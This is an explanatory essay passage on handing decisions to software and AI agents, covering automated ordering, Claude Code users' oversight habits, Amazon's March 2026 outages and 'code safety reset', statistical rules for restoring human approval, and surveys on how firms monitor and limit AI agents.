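Most of the managers seem to have kept a job of some kind. They became "more auditors than doers", as TheWrap puts it in a second excerpt from the book, and learned to correct the software's input data instead of the orders it produced. When the system kept misjudging demand for white socks, a review found 58,000 colour categories in the data, many of them misspellings. Cleaning up the categories fixed the forecasts for every product at once, which overriding sock orders would not have done.

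But there were fewer auditors than there had been managers. One former manager knew of product categories where a team of 12 had shrunk to three. Many of his colleagues moved into product and programme management, where they developed new services. Bloomberg also mentions a rare round of layoffs in 2018.

### Users who loosen their own controls

Programmers who use Claude Code make a similar move without anyone setting them a target. An Anthropic study found that as users gain experience, they more often approve all of the agent's actions automatically, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. This suggests that they are moving from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed ("on the loop").

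By the rule of three, 750 sessions without a disaster support a rate below 0.4% per session, if the user would have noticed a disaster. That is probably good enough for a hobby project but far from good enough for a bank's live database. Users who reach 750 sessions are also a favourable sample, because someone whose files the agent deleted early on may have given up. The extra interruptions may occur because experienced users see trouble sooner, because they give the agent harder work, or because there is more to interrupt when nobody has approved the steps beforehand.

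### What supervisors forget

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the main drawback of such a move in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than routine operation, but the operator now gets less practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had learned the work by doing it by hand, an experience their successors would never have.

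The wholesaler's senior buyer may have placed 90,000 orders over ten years. Her successor, hired after the firm automated ordering, sees perhaps two difficult orders a week. If the software fails and 40 orders a day come back to him, he will handle more in three days than in the previous year.

The loss of skill also weakens the evidence for automation. A buyer who no longer knows what a normal order looks like will catch fewer wrong ones, so each clean month proves less than the one before. (The firm loses her corrections as training data too.)

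Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. The wholesaler could give its buyers 5% of orders, chosen at random, without showing them the software's recommendation. At 40 orders a day, that is two a day and about 450 a year. Some of the buyers' orders will be worse than the software's, but the firm will keep a few people who can order paper and can keep comparing their orders with the software's.

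### Amazon's outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site failed several times in early March 2026. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times, and the company lost about 120,000 orders. A second outage on 5 March lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing product prices. Amazon lost a further 6.3 million orders in that outage, according to internal documents described in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times count of four high-severity incidents in one week.

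Amazon and the press disagree about how much AI contributed to the outages. Business Insider, in a report reposted as *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, said an internal review had named the company's AI assistant, Q, as one of the primary contributors to the 2 March outage. The Financial Times saw two versions of a briefing for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents going back months, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting.

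Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company blamed user error and its own systems, which let the error spread further than they should have.

If that account is right, the AI was still at the first stage, where it recommended and a person decided. The engineer missed the error because it came from an old wiki page, and a second engineer who saw only the resulting change could easily have missed it too.

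Amazon had given a similar explanation for a disruption to its cloud service in December 2025. GeekWire reports that the company blamed a misconfigured role, meaning wrongly set access permissions, and said the same thing could happen with any tool. That is true, but the firm decides what permissions to give an AI tool, so "user error" is a reason to review those permissions more closely before letting the tool do more.

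### What Amazon changed

Amazon may not have introduced the best-known part of its response, a rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on every AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported the rule, relying on the Financial Times, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that these engineers did not need such sign-off.

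The evidence is better for a 90-day "code safety reset" of about 335 critical systems, such as those for ordering and payments. NDTV reports that engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it, and that the changes also had to pass automated reliability checks. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction".

Both accounts could be accurate. Amazon denies adding approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, while the reset reportedly applied to changes in critical systems whether a person or an AI wrote them. That seems the better rule, because a fault in a payment system loses the same orders either way, and an engineer who has been working with an AI assistant may not be able to say which of them wrote what.

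The extra reviews could easily have paid for themselves. If each review took an hour, at $100, and each lost order cost Amazon $5 in profit, the outage of 5 March would have cost $31.5 million. That would pay for 315,000 reviews, or about ten a day for each of the 335 systems throughout the 90 days. This estimate leaves out the cost of delaying useful changes and counts every lost order as gone for good, though many shoppers presumably came back the next day.

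The 90 days would have ended in June 2026. Canadian Occupational Safety mentions longer-term safeguards that were to follow but doesn't describe them, and Amazon's published correction doesn't mention the reset. Even 90 days without a severe outage would have been weak evidence of success, because by the rule of three it would show only that such outages probably happen less than once every 30 days. Amazon could learn more from how many faulty changes the extra reviewers stopped and how many small faults they missed.

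### When to take authority back

Amazon tightened its rules after losing millions of orders. A firm can do better by deciding in advance what would make it restore human approval.

Suppose a firm automated small refunds because the error rate seemed to be below 0.1%. It now checks 500 finished refunds, expecting no errors or perhaps one, and finds three. If the true rate were 0.1%, three or more would turn up only about 1.4% of the time, so the firm should restore approval while it looks for the cause. If it had found two, checking another 500 might be a sensible first step, since two or more would turn up about 9% of the time.

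The firm should require less evidence to return to human approval than to move to full automation. If it returns because of a false alarm, it pays $3 a refund for a few weeks, but if it misses a real problem, it keeps paying for the errors until they stop.

Many companies have criteria for rejecting a single AI output. In KPMG's *Q2 2026 AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology* (2026), a survey of 100 leaders of large American technology firms, 51% said a conflict with legal requirements would trigger an override, and 45% named a low confidence or quality score. But 23% said overrides happened case by case, without formal criteria. Firms in this last group may find it hard to agree that a whole class of decisions should go back to people.

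Organisations also scale back AI agents when the costs outweigh the benefits. Nearly half of business leaders in another KPMG survey had done so, according to Technology Magazine's *While AI Scales, Capabilities Are Tested* (2026).

### Where firms stand

More large firms are using agents widely. In a McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling them, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Technology companies are ahead, at 81% compared with 38% across all industries in Grant Thornton's *Technology industry* (2026).

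The share of organisations that let agents decide alone depends heavily on the survey question. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) surveyed 1,754 senior leaders at organisations that use agents, and 41% said agents could make or approve material business decisions. Fewer let agents start financial transactions (21%) or sign and carry out contracts (19%). In a Tata Consultancy Services survey, only 10% of companies let agents decide in several business functions without human approval, according to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*. The two surveys don't conflict, because a company that lets one agent approve invoices could count towards the 41% but not the 10%.

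In EY's survey, about 65% of organisations said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, and 52% said they monitored most or all of their agents live. Only 6% reported monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents. Those few were more willing to trust agents with financial transactions without prior approval (54%, against 33% of the rest). Ideally, a firm can catch and undo errors before it drops approval, and these figures fit that order. But the answers are self-reported, EY sells advice on such controls, and a confident executive may be inclined to report both strong controls and trust in agents.

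*Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026) cites a KPMG survey, released in October 2026, in which the share of technology firms barring autonomous decisions in some high-risk uses rose from 22% to 67% in one quarter. The increase seems to reflect alarm in the industry.

KPMG's earlier reports make that unlikely. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q1 2026* (2026), about two thirds of technology leaders already said they "have identified high-risk use-cases where autonomous agent decision-making is not allowed". If Blake's figures are right, the share would have had to fall to 22% in the spring and then return to roughly its earlier level. KPMG's second-quarter report on the sector doesn't include the figure.

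With about 100 respondents, chance alone could move a result by about ten points either way, but not by 45. A change in who answered, or in how KPMG presented the options, seems more likely than that a hundred large companies dropped their rules in April and restored them by October. KPMG's results had also jumped in its survey for the third quarter of 2025, when the share of firms that weren't yet comfortable with autonomous agents and would require human oversight rose from 45% to 61% in three months (KPMG, 2025).

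The wording also sets a low bar, because a firm that forbids agents to do one thing, such as dismiss staff, gives the same answer as a firm that forbids almost everything. In the KPMG survey that Cybersecurity Dive describes, 43% of businesses across industries had marked out forbidden uses. KPMG's "human-in-the-loop" option is also looser than its name suggests, because it means that a person "validates outputs but does not oversee each agentic action or decision". A firm could choose it even if its agents take hundreds of steps that nobody approves.
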